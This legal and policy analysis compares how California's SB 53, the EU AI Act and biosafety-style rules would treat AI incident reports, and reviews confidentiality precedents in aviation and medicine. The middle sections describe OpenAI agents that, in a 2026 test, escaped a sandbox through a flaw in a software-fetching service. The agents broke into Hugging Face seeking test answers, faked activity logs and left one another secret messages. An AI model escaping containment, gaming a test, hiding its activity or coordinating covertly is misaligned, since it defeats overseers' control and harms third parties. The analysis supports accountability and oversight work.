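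The third step would probably decide the case. The courts have accepted general presumptions for several kinds of Commission file. In *Commission v EnBW* (2014), a German energy company wanted the file on a cartel of electrical equipment makers because it thought it had overpaid them and meant to sue. The Court of Justice held that the Commission could presume that releasing the file would harm both the companies' commercial interests and its own investigation. Competition law already limited who could see the file and how they could use it, and a general request would have bypassed those limits. The presumption applied even though the Commission had already fined the cartel, because the companies' court challenges were pending.

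The Commission would presumably argue that Articles 55(3) and 78 do the same for incident reports. The journalist could reply that Article 78 requires officials to protect confidentiality "in accordance with Union or national law", and that the access regulation is Union law. The Commission would probably win while the AI Office was investigating the company. Its case would be weaker for a report that led to no investigation, because Article 78 lists interests to protect and doesn't make a whole class of document secret.

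Without a presumption of confidentiality, companies have to justify secrecy passage by passage. In *PTC Therapeutics v EMA* (2020), a drug company tried to stop the European Medicines Agency from releasing a clinical study report, with a few passages redacted, to a rival. The Court of Justice sided with the agency because the company hadn't shown specifically how releasing the rest would harm it.

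In a closer parallel that never reached court, the same agency refused an Irish man's request for reports of suspected serious reactions to an acne drug. His son had killed himself after taking the drug. The European Ombudsman recommended in 2010 that the agency release the reports, and the agency agreed. Those reports, like the ones that go to the AI Office, described harm that a company's product might have caused.

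The public-interest override is harder to use than it sounds. In 2018 the German politician Patrick Breyer asked an EU agency for documents about iBorderCtrl, a publicly funded research project that tested an AI lie detector for border checks. In 2021 the General Court annulled part of the agency's refusal, but it didn't accept that the need for public debate about the technology overrode the developers' commercial interests, partly because the project would publish results. The Court of Justice upheld that judgment in 2023.

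The Dublin journalist would do better to argue that other hospitals were using the same agent and couldn't protect their patients without the report. If the harm had involved pollution, the journalist could also use another regulation that presumes an overriding public interest in disclosing information about emissions into the environment. That presumption doesn't apply where the exception for investigations does.

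Unlike SB 53's exemption, the exceptions normally expire after 30 years, although those for privacy and commercial interests can last longer.

### What the Commission must publish

The AI Act doesn't require the Commission to publish anything about the incidents that model providers report, not even a yearly total. The Commission must publish a list of the general-purpose models with systemic risk. Every four years from 2029, it must also publish a review of how the act is working, but the review doesn't have to include incident figures. California, by contrast, will send its legislature an aggregated report on incidents each year.

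National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product safety rules, have a broader duty to inform the public. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019) requires them to publish any information they consider relevant to protecting end users. The AI Act gives the AI Office the powers of such an authority over products that a company builds on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The act doesn't explicitly attach the duty to inform to those powers. One could argue that the duty comes with them, but that argument wouldn't cover a model that other firms put into their products.

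The public may see signs of an incident in a company's publications. Signatories must update their report on a model when serious incidents or near misses undermine the report's conclusions. They must then publish a summary if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, but may remove sensitive commercial and security details. A careful reader might notice a new safeguard and guess that something had gone wrong.

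If the Commission published totals, they would be as hard to anonymise as Cal OES's will be. The safety chapter's drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. They also warned that the act's computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, which would make the totals easier to anonymise but the providers harder to supervise.

### Sending reports abroad

Article 78(5) lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU. The exchange must be necessary and comply with the relevant international and trade agreements. A confidentiality arrangement between the regulator's country and the EU or the member state must also guarantee adequate protection.

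Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with foreign regulators, but only under a confidentiality arrangement, and it doesn't require them to share. A model that harms people in Ireland may be running in Virginia on software written in San Francisco, so an American agency could well need the incident report. But the Freedom of Information Act would apply to the agency's copy. An arrangement with the United States would have to address this, perhaps by having the US government classify the reports, as it can with information that foreign governments supply in confidence.

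California is a harder case because it is a state, not a country. The Commission would have to decide whether Cal OES counts as a regulatory authority of a third country, and the text can be read either way.

### Enforcement and the missing count

The reporting duty began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for another year. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes that year as a grace period for providers to work with the AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models and restrict or withdraw them from the European market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

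A company therefore has more to lose both by hiding an incident from Brussels and by filing a report that reveals a breach. The AI Office has few people to find hidden incidents. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. The Code's drafters had recommended 100 for the office's safety unit.

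The Commission doesn't appear to have published a count of the reports it has received. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 how many incidents had happened, as part of its inquiries into both companies. It may only have been checking its own records, but it would have had less reason to ask if it had been confident that it had received a report of every incident.

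In September 2026 a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about a German wiki that its agents had taken over. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, the consultant Hennis (2026) doubts that the event met the legal definition and suggests that the no-admission clause made it easier to file anyway. That would be a point in favour of the clause. But the Commission didn't reveal when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported the incident before or after it became news.

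## How would the 2026 AI agent escapes and a theft of model weights be handled under each law?

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped the system meant to contain them and broke into another AI company. An agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself, running programs and using websites as it goes. The incident drew far more attention than the wiki takeover. California's emergency office concluded that SB 53 didn't require a report.

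### The July intrusion

*How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, an article from the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, describes an escape during an OpenAI test of its models' hacking ability. OpenAI had switched off the safety filters that normally stop the models from attacking computers. It confined them to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only link to the outside was a service that fetched software. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved through OpenAI's research network and reached a machine with internet access. They then reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, might be storing the answers to the test.

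Between 9 and 13 July the agents carried out about 17,600 actions on the internet, according to a Politico report quoted in the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the background paper for a legislative hearing. They got into parts of Hugging Face's live systems. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that around 1,200 agents had found a message board where agents left one another notes, and that 700 joined the attack.

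Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents they were. On 16 July it announced the breach and blamed an autonomous agent system running on an unknown model (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). On 21 July OpenAI announced that the models were its own, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

OpenAI seems to have learned of the attack from its victim. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, attributes this account to OpenAI. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites Reuters for a similar version, in which OpenAI noticed the attack only well after the threat was over and the FBI knew of it. But Mission Local reports that OpenAI also acknowledged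 detecting irregular activity in May. These dates matter because a reporting deadline usually runs from the day a company discovers the incident.

### Testing the Cal OES verdict

On 10 August two committees of the California Assembly held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of Cal OES's homeland security division, told them that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. A Cal OES spokesperson later told the site that the law isn't meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

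Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had reached a similar but more tentative view in July. They compared the event with SB 53's four kinds of incident, three of which require actual harm. None of those three applied because, although OpenAI had certainly lost control of its models, the intrusion injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

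Deception is the only remaining category, and it has three conditions. The model must have used deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena couldn't tell whether this had happened, because no public account showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published an investigation that OpenAI had allowed them to carry out. They found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs and left one another secret messages. Snow had testified before these findings were published.

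The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to elicit it. KQED reads this condition as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and therefore the whole event. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking on a set task in a controlled environment and, as far as they knew, hadn't planned for an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the wording better and avoids a loophole. On KQED's reading, a developer could escape reporting almost anything its models did by calling the occasion a test.

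The last condition, which Arnold and Llerena think is the hardest to satisfy, is that the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk. They argue that most improvements in a model's abilities raise the potential harm, and that the intrusion came nowhere near causing mass injury. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk mentions models that carry out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight or evade their developer's control, and these agents did both.

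California's attorney general argued in the November complaint that a future loss of control could endanger almost any product or service that relies on a computer system or the internet. The attorney general made that argument to win a lawsuit under other laws, so it doesn't bind Cal OES. But it would be awkward for the state to claim both that the episode threatened so much and that it showed no material increase in catastrophic risk. The case for a reportable incident looked considerably stronger in November than on 10 August.

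Arnold and Llerena also point out that a developer must work out whether its model deceived it, and how much risk that revealed, before it knows whether it has to report, even though officials need the report to answer the same questions. Even the Assembly's background paper left deception out, describing SB 53 as a law about incidents that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage. At the hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

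If OpenAI had told Cal OES in confidence anyway, the secrecy clause might not have protected its report. The clause covers reports of critical safety incidents, and Cal OES didn't consider this to be one. A journalist could have argued that the report was therefore an ordinary public record, which Cal OES had to release apart from trade secrets and other protected passages. Cal OES might well have won that argument, but a cautious company lawyer wouldn't have wanted to rely on that.

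### The EU duty and the research exclusion

The EU's rules don't depend on deception, but they may not cover this kind of testing. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development on models before a company puts them on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exclusion covers the summer's incidents, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). The act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that a company is using for research or development before release. The lawyers' argument is reasonable for the unreleased model.

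This argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI made Sol widely available on 9 July (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*), the same day the agents' activity on the internet began. If the release included Europe, Sol was already on the EU market when it helped break into Hugging Face. OpenAI could reply that the agents ran on a version with reduced safeguards, which it never offered to customers. The AI Office could answer that reducing the safeguards doesn't make it a different model.

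"Testing" may also be the wrong word for what happened. OpenAI had set its agents a test that didn't include breaking into another company. The exclusion doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", but the act uses that phrase for trials a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory, so it doesn't neatly fit an accident. The act's preamble helps the AI Office, because it applies the reporting duty to incidents caused by a model's development. But a preamble only guides interpretation and can't create a duty that the articles exclude.

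If the act does apply, the intrusion must still have led to one of the four harms it lists. KQED reported in July that nobody yet knew whether the agents had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners. If they took Europeans' personal data, the intrusion would most naturally count as a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Otherwise the AI Office would have to treat a break-in at a company's servers as serious harm to property. Herbosch and Bastians thought the intrusion was reportable, and OpenAI would have had trouble arguing otherwise after signing a code that lists serious cybersecurity breaches.

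That code gives signatories five days to report. OpenAI knew of its models' part by 21 July, so its first report was due by 26 July. If the event had counted under California's law, the company could have waited until 5 August. The European duty was already in force, but the Commission could not fine anyone for ignoring it until 2 August.

### If escape alone were enough

The select agent rules don't apply to software, but they are easy to apply by analogy. A laboratory must report when a pathogen gets past the primary barriers, whether or not anyone falls ill. If the sandbox is equivalent to a sealed cabinet, OpenAI's agents escaped when they reached the research network, before they reached the internet. OpenAI would have had to call the regulator immediately on discovering the escape and send a full form within seven days. Neither report would have required anyone to decide whether the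 agents were deceptive or how much catastrophic risk they posed.

Such a rule would produce many more reports. According to the California Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. All the registered select agent laboratories in the United States together reported 83 releases in 2024. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's total may cover more or less than a year and a loss of control is defined differently from a release.

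Most of the reported incidents would presumably be near misses, and a regulator would learn from them which kinds of sandbox fail. It would not learn of escapes that the developer had missed. Similarly, the Army's Dugway site shipped live anthrax for a decade without reporting it because the site hadn't noticed the anthrax was live.

Borrowing the laboratory rules' trigger, a breach of containment, would also create a loophole. A developer that tested its agents with open internet access would have nothing to report, because there would be no sandbox to escape. Laboratories can't avoid reporting this way because the government sets containment standards for dangerous pathogens. AI developers choose their own containment, so a reporting rule based on breaches would also need to require minimum containment.

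The secrecy would be stricter than in California or Europe, because federal officials could not release even a redacted copy of OpenAI's notification under FOIA. Hugging Face would still have been free to publish what it knew, so the public would have heard about the intrusion on 16 July under any of the three laws.

### A theft that hurts nobody

Suppose a company notices on Monday 11 January 2027 that someone has used a contractor's password to copy the weights of an unreleased model. The company doesn't know who did it. The thief hasn't used the model to hurt anyone, and perhaps never will.

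SB 53 does not require the developer to report the theft. Arnold and Llerena found that the New York and Illinois laws define a critical safety incident identically, so those laws do not require a report either. SB 53 does require a large developer to explain in its published framework how it protects unreleased weights from theft, but the developer has no duty to tell even the state that this protection failed.

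In Europe, the Code's deadline would be 16 January. The research exclusion is a poor fit for a theft, but the act's definition of a general-purpose model may still leave out an unreleased model. A quiet theft also counts as a serious incident only if the AI Office can treat it as harm to property. The European duty is therefore least certain for an unreleased model, which is probably the kind a thief would most want.

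Under the select agent approach, the company would call the police and the regulator that same Monday. It would send the full form by 18 January, even if the police had recovered the copy by then. The government would know within hours, but the public could count on seeing only one more theft in a yearly total.

The table compares the two events. The select agent rows imagine an equivalent federal rule for AI models.

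| Event and law | Who must hear of it | Deadline | What the public may see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion, SB 53 | Nobody, in Cal OES's view; Cal OES, if the deception counted | 15 days after discovery, if it counted | Not the report; perhaps a mention in an anonymised yearly summary |
| Hugging Face intrusion, EU AI Act | The AI Office, unless the research exclusion applies | 5 days for a company that has signed the Code | Whatever the Commission releases on request, after redaction; no yearly total |
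| Hugging Face intrusion, select agent logic | The regulator | Immediately, with a full form within 7 days | A yearly total; FOIA officers can't release the report |
| Theft of weights, SB 53 | Nobody, unless someone is later injured | None | Nothing |
| Theft of weights, EU AI Act | The AI Office, though a company could dispute it | 5 days for a company that has signed the Code | Whatever the Commission releases on request, after redaction; no yearly total |
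| Theft of weights, select agent logic | The police and the regulator | Immediately, with a full form within 7 days | A yearly total; FOIA officers can't release the report |

Disclosure of a weight theft depends on these rules much more than disclosure of the intrusion did. Hugging Face had logs of the attack and customers to answer to, so it had good reason to publish. When someone copies a company's weights, the company is the victim and may be the only party besides the thief that knows. If the law doesn't require the company to report the theft, there may be no outside victim to disclose it.

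### What became public, and who revealed it

OpenAI's first statement left out a great deal. Outside experts, and employees of OpenAI and its competitors, publicly asked how strong the sandbox had been, what instructions the agents had received and how long OpenAI had taken to notice. In July, Arnold and Llerena predicted that this public discussion would greatly improve further investigation. According to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident at a media event. A day later, OpenAI promised to publish a technical report.

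OpenAI did publish an analysis of more than 30 pages. It includes a list of key technical events and a plan to harden the company's research systems, monitor its models' reasoning and centralise its response to incidents. In Europe such an analysis would normally go to the AI Office in a confidential final report, so the public got something close to what a regulator would receive.

OpenAI limited the outside investigation. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood could examine only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. A company's interests and the public's are most likely to differ on those questions. The investigators still made the faked logs public, and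 these are the best evidence that SB 53's deception category applied.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A misconfigured test environment had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July, according to the California State Assembly paper. SB 53 probably didn't require Anthropic to report any of the three, since nothing in the paper's account of them suggests an injury or deception. A rule requiring reports of escapes would have covered all three once Anthropic noticed them.

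This is the clearest example from 2026 of one company's disclosure leading another to find its own failures. Anthropic had the evidence in its records but looked for it only after reading about another company's accident. If OpenAI had reported only to Cal OES, in confidence, Anthropic might not have looked, because Cal OES has no channel for passing reports to rival companies. This is only one example, though, and Hugging Face had already made the matter public.

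OpenAI's other cases came out more slowly. Reuters revealed in September that the company's agents had hijacked a German website in May. On 30 September OpenAI announced that it had sent notices to 100 third parties, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, written for a privacy professionals' association. OpenAI's models had got round these organisations' security, disrupted their online services or otherwise harmed their websites. Agents had also gained unauthorised access to government websites in Australia and the United States.

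Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that in June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. The government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

None of the three laws would clearly have given Australians an earlier warning. The breach injured nobody, so SB 53 wouldn't have applied unless deception was involved. The AI Act's fundamental-rights category covers violations of obligations under EU law, which probably don't extend to Australian health records, although a breach of a Dutch health portal could easily have qualified. Under the select agent approach, OpenAI would have had to tell the American regulator as soon as it discovered the escape, but the regulator would have had no duty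 to tell the Australian government.

The public first learned of these events from a victim, the companies, journalists and investigators OpenAI had invited in, not from any regulator's incident file. KQED observed in July that other developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI, had disclosed nothing similar, and that this didn't show they had nothing to disclose. Meta has since disclosed an incident.

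### Investigations and a lawsuit

State attorneys general acted without waiting for an incident report. On 3 August, Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird led a coalition of 15 states in writing to OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena three weeks later. Members of Congress also demanded records, with little success.

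California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) adds that his office was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

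The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which long predate frontier AI, but not SB 53. The state can therefore sue a company over an event that falls below SB 53's reporting threshold. Bonta is seeking civil penalties and a court order against the conduct.

Much of the complaint concerns information that Bonta alleges OpenAI withheld. He alleges that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, who said the suit seemed "to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major lab had identified. Pusateri also said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office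 and would continue to share information.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December, via Reuters, that the European Commission planned to make its inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic formal investigations as soon as that month. The Commission can demand documents and test models, so it can ask about the months that METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine.

### Should a company speak first?

If a developer's AI agent broke into a small firm's server and left without the firm noticing or anyone being injured, the developer's lawyers might study the events of 2026 to decide whether to disclose the break-in.

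The lawyers would find that staying silent had repeatedly failed to keep incidents secret. Hugging Face had published within days of the attack. The German website's takeover stayed out of the news for about four months, and the Australian breach stayed hidden from the government for about three. But the record would not include any companies that kept quiet and got away with it, so the lawyers can't work out the odds of being found out.

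Admissions can also hurt the companies that make them. OpenAI gave the attorney general's office its figure of more than 80 losses of control, which then appeared in a public complaint and in headlines. SB 53's secrecy clause wouldn't have prevented this, because it doesn't stop the attorney general from using a report in court. Arnold and Llerena worry that as long as reporting is almost entirely voluntary, companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't cooperate.

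Disclosing only part of what happened may be the worst choice. OpenAI disclosed more than the law required, and the attorney general still accuses it of stonewalling, partly because each disclosure raised questions about the next incident. Anthropic reviewed its tests, published three cases together within nine days of OpenAI's announcement, and isn't a defendant in California's suit. That difference in treatment may reflect the harm done rather than Anthropic's candour, since OpenAI's agents attacked another company for days and Anthropic's cases began with a misconfigured test. Anthropic's openness also didn't prevent the Commission from getting involved.

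The advice to a developer would probably depend on who else could find out. If the victim keeps good logs, the developer should call the victim immediately, because otherwise the victim will decide when the incident becomes public and give the first account of it. If weights are stolen, no outside victim is likely to speak, California requires no report, and an announcement could invite lawsuits and alarm customers. A company that thought only of its own interests might therefore tell only the FBI.

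Employees also have to weigh what they tell outsiders. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees after accusing them of sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. Duball reports that one of them had been the company's point of contact with METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face review. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its trust. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that they dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Whoever is right, researchers at other developers now have a reason to say less if they are asked to brief outside investigators.

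## What happened to reporting in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity when reports were made confidential?

AI companies and their employees had few precedents in their own industry when they decided in 2026 what to disclose. Airlines, hospitals, device makers and network operators have faced the same decision for decades. Some governments changed their secrecy rules on a known date, and a few counted the reports before and after the change.

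### Why publicity could work either way

People who report their own mistakes create evidence against themselves. Employers can use it to dismiss them, regulators to suspend their licences, prosecutors to charge them and injured people to sue them. Keeping the report from the public doesn't directly prevent any of this, but it can help, because employers and prosecutors sometimes act only after a news story appears, and because injured people's lawyers can't use records requests to look for cases.

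In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim compared incident reporting in nine American industries, from nuclear power to dams. They found that people and companies commonly give legal uncertainty and fear of liability as top reasons for not reporting. In one survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from disclosure in lawsuits, though what they would actually do may differ. Companies that fear lawsuits may also keep fewer records and so have less to learn from.

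Companies also worry that rivals will learn from their reports, though how much depends on the industry. A report about a confusing runway has no commercial value to a competing airline, but a full account of why an AI model deceived its testers might describe the model's training data and methods, which developers already guard closely.

Critics of secrecy agree that publicity hurts companies, but they want companies to avoid it by having fewer failures. Kolt and colleagues argue that less cautious developers would have a reason to invest more in safety if outside experts could check their safety claims. Outsiders can also learn from a published failure and ask the regulator how it responded. Wei and Heim note, though, that a regulator may avoid asking for reports that could damage its own reputation.

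Careful companies might benefit from openness too. Sean McGregor, who launched a public database of AI incidents, argues in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that without good official statistics, even the most responsible company takes the blame for harm done by the least responsible.

Publicity can discourage failures or discourage people from reporting them, depending largely on whether the failure would become known anyway. An airline can't hide a crash, so it can avoid the publicity only by preventing the crash. But an air traffic controller who lets two aircraft pass too close may be the only person who noticed, and can avoid publicity by not reporting it. Publicity is therefore likely to discourage reports of near misses the most.

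### Denmark before and after 2001

Denmark lost the confidentiality of its aviation safety reports and regained it within five years. In the 1990s, pilots voluntarily reported safety problems to the aviation regulator. The regulator kept the reports to itself, but no law shielded them from the press or protected the pilots from prosecution. In 1997, the freedom-of-information act forced the regulator to reveal the reports' contents. According to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen 2007), aircraft operators reproached the regulator, the accident investigation board stopped giving it supplementary information, and the number of reports in 1998 was half that of 1996.

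The rules on punishment apparently hadn't changed, so the loss of secrecy is the obvious explanation. Christensen was a director at the regulator, which by 2007 was promoting its confidential system to other countries. His slides give the proportion without the underlying counts. Publicity may also have made punishment more likely, since prosecutors could learn of incidents from newspapers. Even so, this is the best evidence from any industry that secrecy can affect reporting by itself.

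Air traffic controllers feared sanctions, so they were not reporting losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer than the rules allow. In 2000 the chairman of their association explained the problem on prime-time television. A parliamentary committee then asked the industry to make its case, and in 2001 parliament unanimously changed the law.

Denmark's new system made reporting compulsory for airline and private pilots, controllers, certified mechanics and certified airports. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), anyone who reported within 72 hours was immune from prosecution and discipline, except in cases of an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. The reports became exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and anyone who breached their confidentiality could be penalized.

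| | 1996 | 1998 | After August 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the press get reports? | Not in practice | Yes | No |
| Could a report lead to punishment? | Yes | Yes | No, with a few exceptions |
| Did the law require reports? | No | No | Yes |
| Number of reports | Starting level | Half the 1996 level | Pilots' reports up by more than 75% on the old system |

Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System* (2003), a paper for an international aviation conference, gives a total of 3,617 reports for 2002. Reports averaged about 3,700 a year until early 2007, so the increase lasted.

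Controllers' reports increased far more, from 15 to 980 in the first year, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) by GAIN, a network of airlines, unions and regulators. But the earlier 15 seem to have all been losses of separation, and the new rules also required reports of many lesser events, such as equipment failures. Reports of losses of separation rose to between 40 and 50. That threefold increase is still large, and it is a fairer measure of how much franker the controllers became.

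The pilots' figures suggest that secrecy mattered a lot to them. If they filed 100 reports in 1996 and 50 in 1998, and the number stayed at 50 until the law changed, an increase of 75% would bring it to about 88, still below the 1996 level. Immunity, a legal duty and guaranteed secrecy together may have done little more than return reporting to its level when only the regulator read the reports. The calculation is rough because Denmark's paper says only that the increase exceeded 75% and doesn't give a base year.

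Immunity probably mattered more to controllers than confidentiality, since they had named sanctions as the problem. But they raised concerns about both when Naviair, Denmark's air traffic control company, briefed them on the new law. Naviair also hired six investigators, told each reporter what the investigation had found, and held safety briefings twice a year. Controllers who saw their reports lead to changes had another reason to send more.

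Much of this evidence comes from Peter Nørbjerg, who ran incident investigation at Naviair. GAIN, SKYbrary, and Dekker and Laursen all draw on his account. Dekker and Laursen write that reporting systems "all show a huge increase" after moving to confidentiality, but they also attribute the increase to people's freedom from retribution, so their finding doesn't separate the effects of the two protections.

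The Danish law still required the regulator to publish statistics twice a year, with identifying details removed. The regulator also published annual summaries, which from 2004 included analysis and an account of what it had done in response. The reports showed that private pilots were entering runways without permission, mostly at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. After a campaign in autumn 2002, these incidents peaked at 52 in 2003 and fell to nine in 2006. Total reporting held steady over the same period, so the fall was probably real.

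New Zealand's experience suggests that confidentiality can't overcome a fear of punishment. Its aviation regulator lets people who report incidents ask to keep their identity confidential, and GAIN notes that they rarely ask. The regulator nonetheless believed that many people hesitated to report, because the law could treat a careless mistake that endangered a flight as an offence.

### Pilots, controllers and railways in the United States

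In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit high ground on its approach to Washington, killing 92 people. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier, and United had warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines. The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funds and NASA runs.

NASA doesn't regulate airlines, so pilots can tell it things they wouldn't tell the FAA. NASA removes names and other identifying details from each report. The FAA may not use the reports in enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within 10 days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation some other way.

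NASA also publishes many of the reports, without identifying details, in a database that anyone can search. The ASRS therefore conceals who made a report but not its contents, whereas the select agent clause exempts both from disclosure under FOIA.

The ASRS had received more than two million reports by 2023. Both protections date from its early years, so its totals can't show which one persuaded people to report. A later programme for air traffic controllers provides better evidence. Controllers could already report to the ASRS in confidence, but Rosenkrans (2012) writes that they filed far more reports after the FAA created the Air Traffic Safety Action Program. ASRS officials also thought the newer reports were more candid and detailed. The FAA, which employs the controllers, ran the programme with their union and agreed not to discipline them for honest mistakes they reported. Controllers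 already had confidentiality, so that promise is a more likely explanation for the increase.

Evidence from the Netherlands points the same way. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport had to abandon its take-off because a tug was towing a Boeing 747 across the runway. Prosecutors charged three controllers, and the court found them partly to blame but imposed no punishment. The aviation journalist Julian Moxon cites Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic control in Europe, as saying that the prosecution led to a 50% fall in reporting. Reports in Denmark fell by the same proportion between 1996 and 1998. The Dutch case involved public hearings as well as a prosecution, so fear of punishment may not explain the whole fall. But even though the controllers went unpunished, the risk of punishment was apparently enough to deter people from reporting.

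The Confidential Close Call Reporting System, the American railways' copy of the ASRS, also sends reports to NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined when government auditors examined it in 2022. Wei and Heim add that some companies withdrew because they thought it ineffective. Railway workers can use the system only if their employer has joined, so protections for workers don't persuade reluctant companies to join. In aviation, the FAA had consulted the industry early in designing the ASRS.

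### Hospitals

In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients a year. Its report, *To Err Is Human*, proposed requiring hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries to their state and giving the public access to the information. Reports of lesser harm and near misses would be voluntary, and Congress would protect them from use in lawsuits.

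The proposal fits the fact that a crash is harder to keep secret than a near miss. A patient's family usually knows that the patient has died, even if it doesn't know why, so the hospital can't keep the death entirely secret. If a nurse catches the wrong drug before giving it, nobody else may notice. The public half of the proposal would have covered few events. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, and 82% caused none.

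Congress made only the confidential half national law. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospitals and doctors can send reports to expert bodies called patient safety organisations. Outsiders can't get those reports under FOIA, courts generally can't order their release, and employers may not punish staff for reporting in good faith. An injured patient can still sue using the medical record, which the act doesn't protect.

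The act granted secrecy, protection in court and protection at work together, so its results can't show which of them encourages reporting. There was also no earlier national system to compare it with. The survey of physicians is a better clue because it asked about lawsuits, and a report kept from the public can still end up in court.

Each state decides whether hospitals must report grave harm and whether to name the hospitals. Minnesota publishes the number of serious events, such as surgery on the wrong part of the body, at each hospital. Pennsylvania keeps hospitals' names confidential and receives well over 200,000 reports a year, while Minnesota receives a few hundred.

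The Pennsylvania and Minnesota totals are not comparable, because Pennsylvania collects near misses and Minnesota collects only a short list of very serious events. A fair test would compare the same kind of event in both states, such as surgical tools left inside patients, and check the reports against medical records. Minnesota's hospitals did continue to report under their own names, which is unsurprising because these events are hard to hide and the law requires hospitals to disclose them.

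### The hidden device reports

In the United States, manufacturers of medical devices must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their products. The FDA publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE, which doctors and researchers use to look for dangerous devices. But from 1997 it also let some manufacturers report certain incidents in quarterly summaries, which it kept out of MAUDE.

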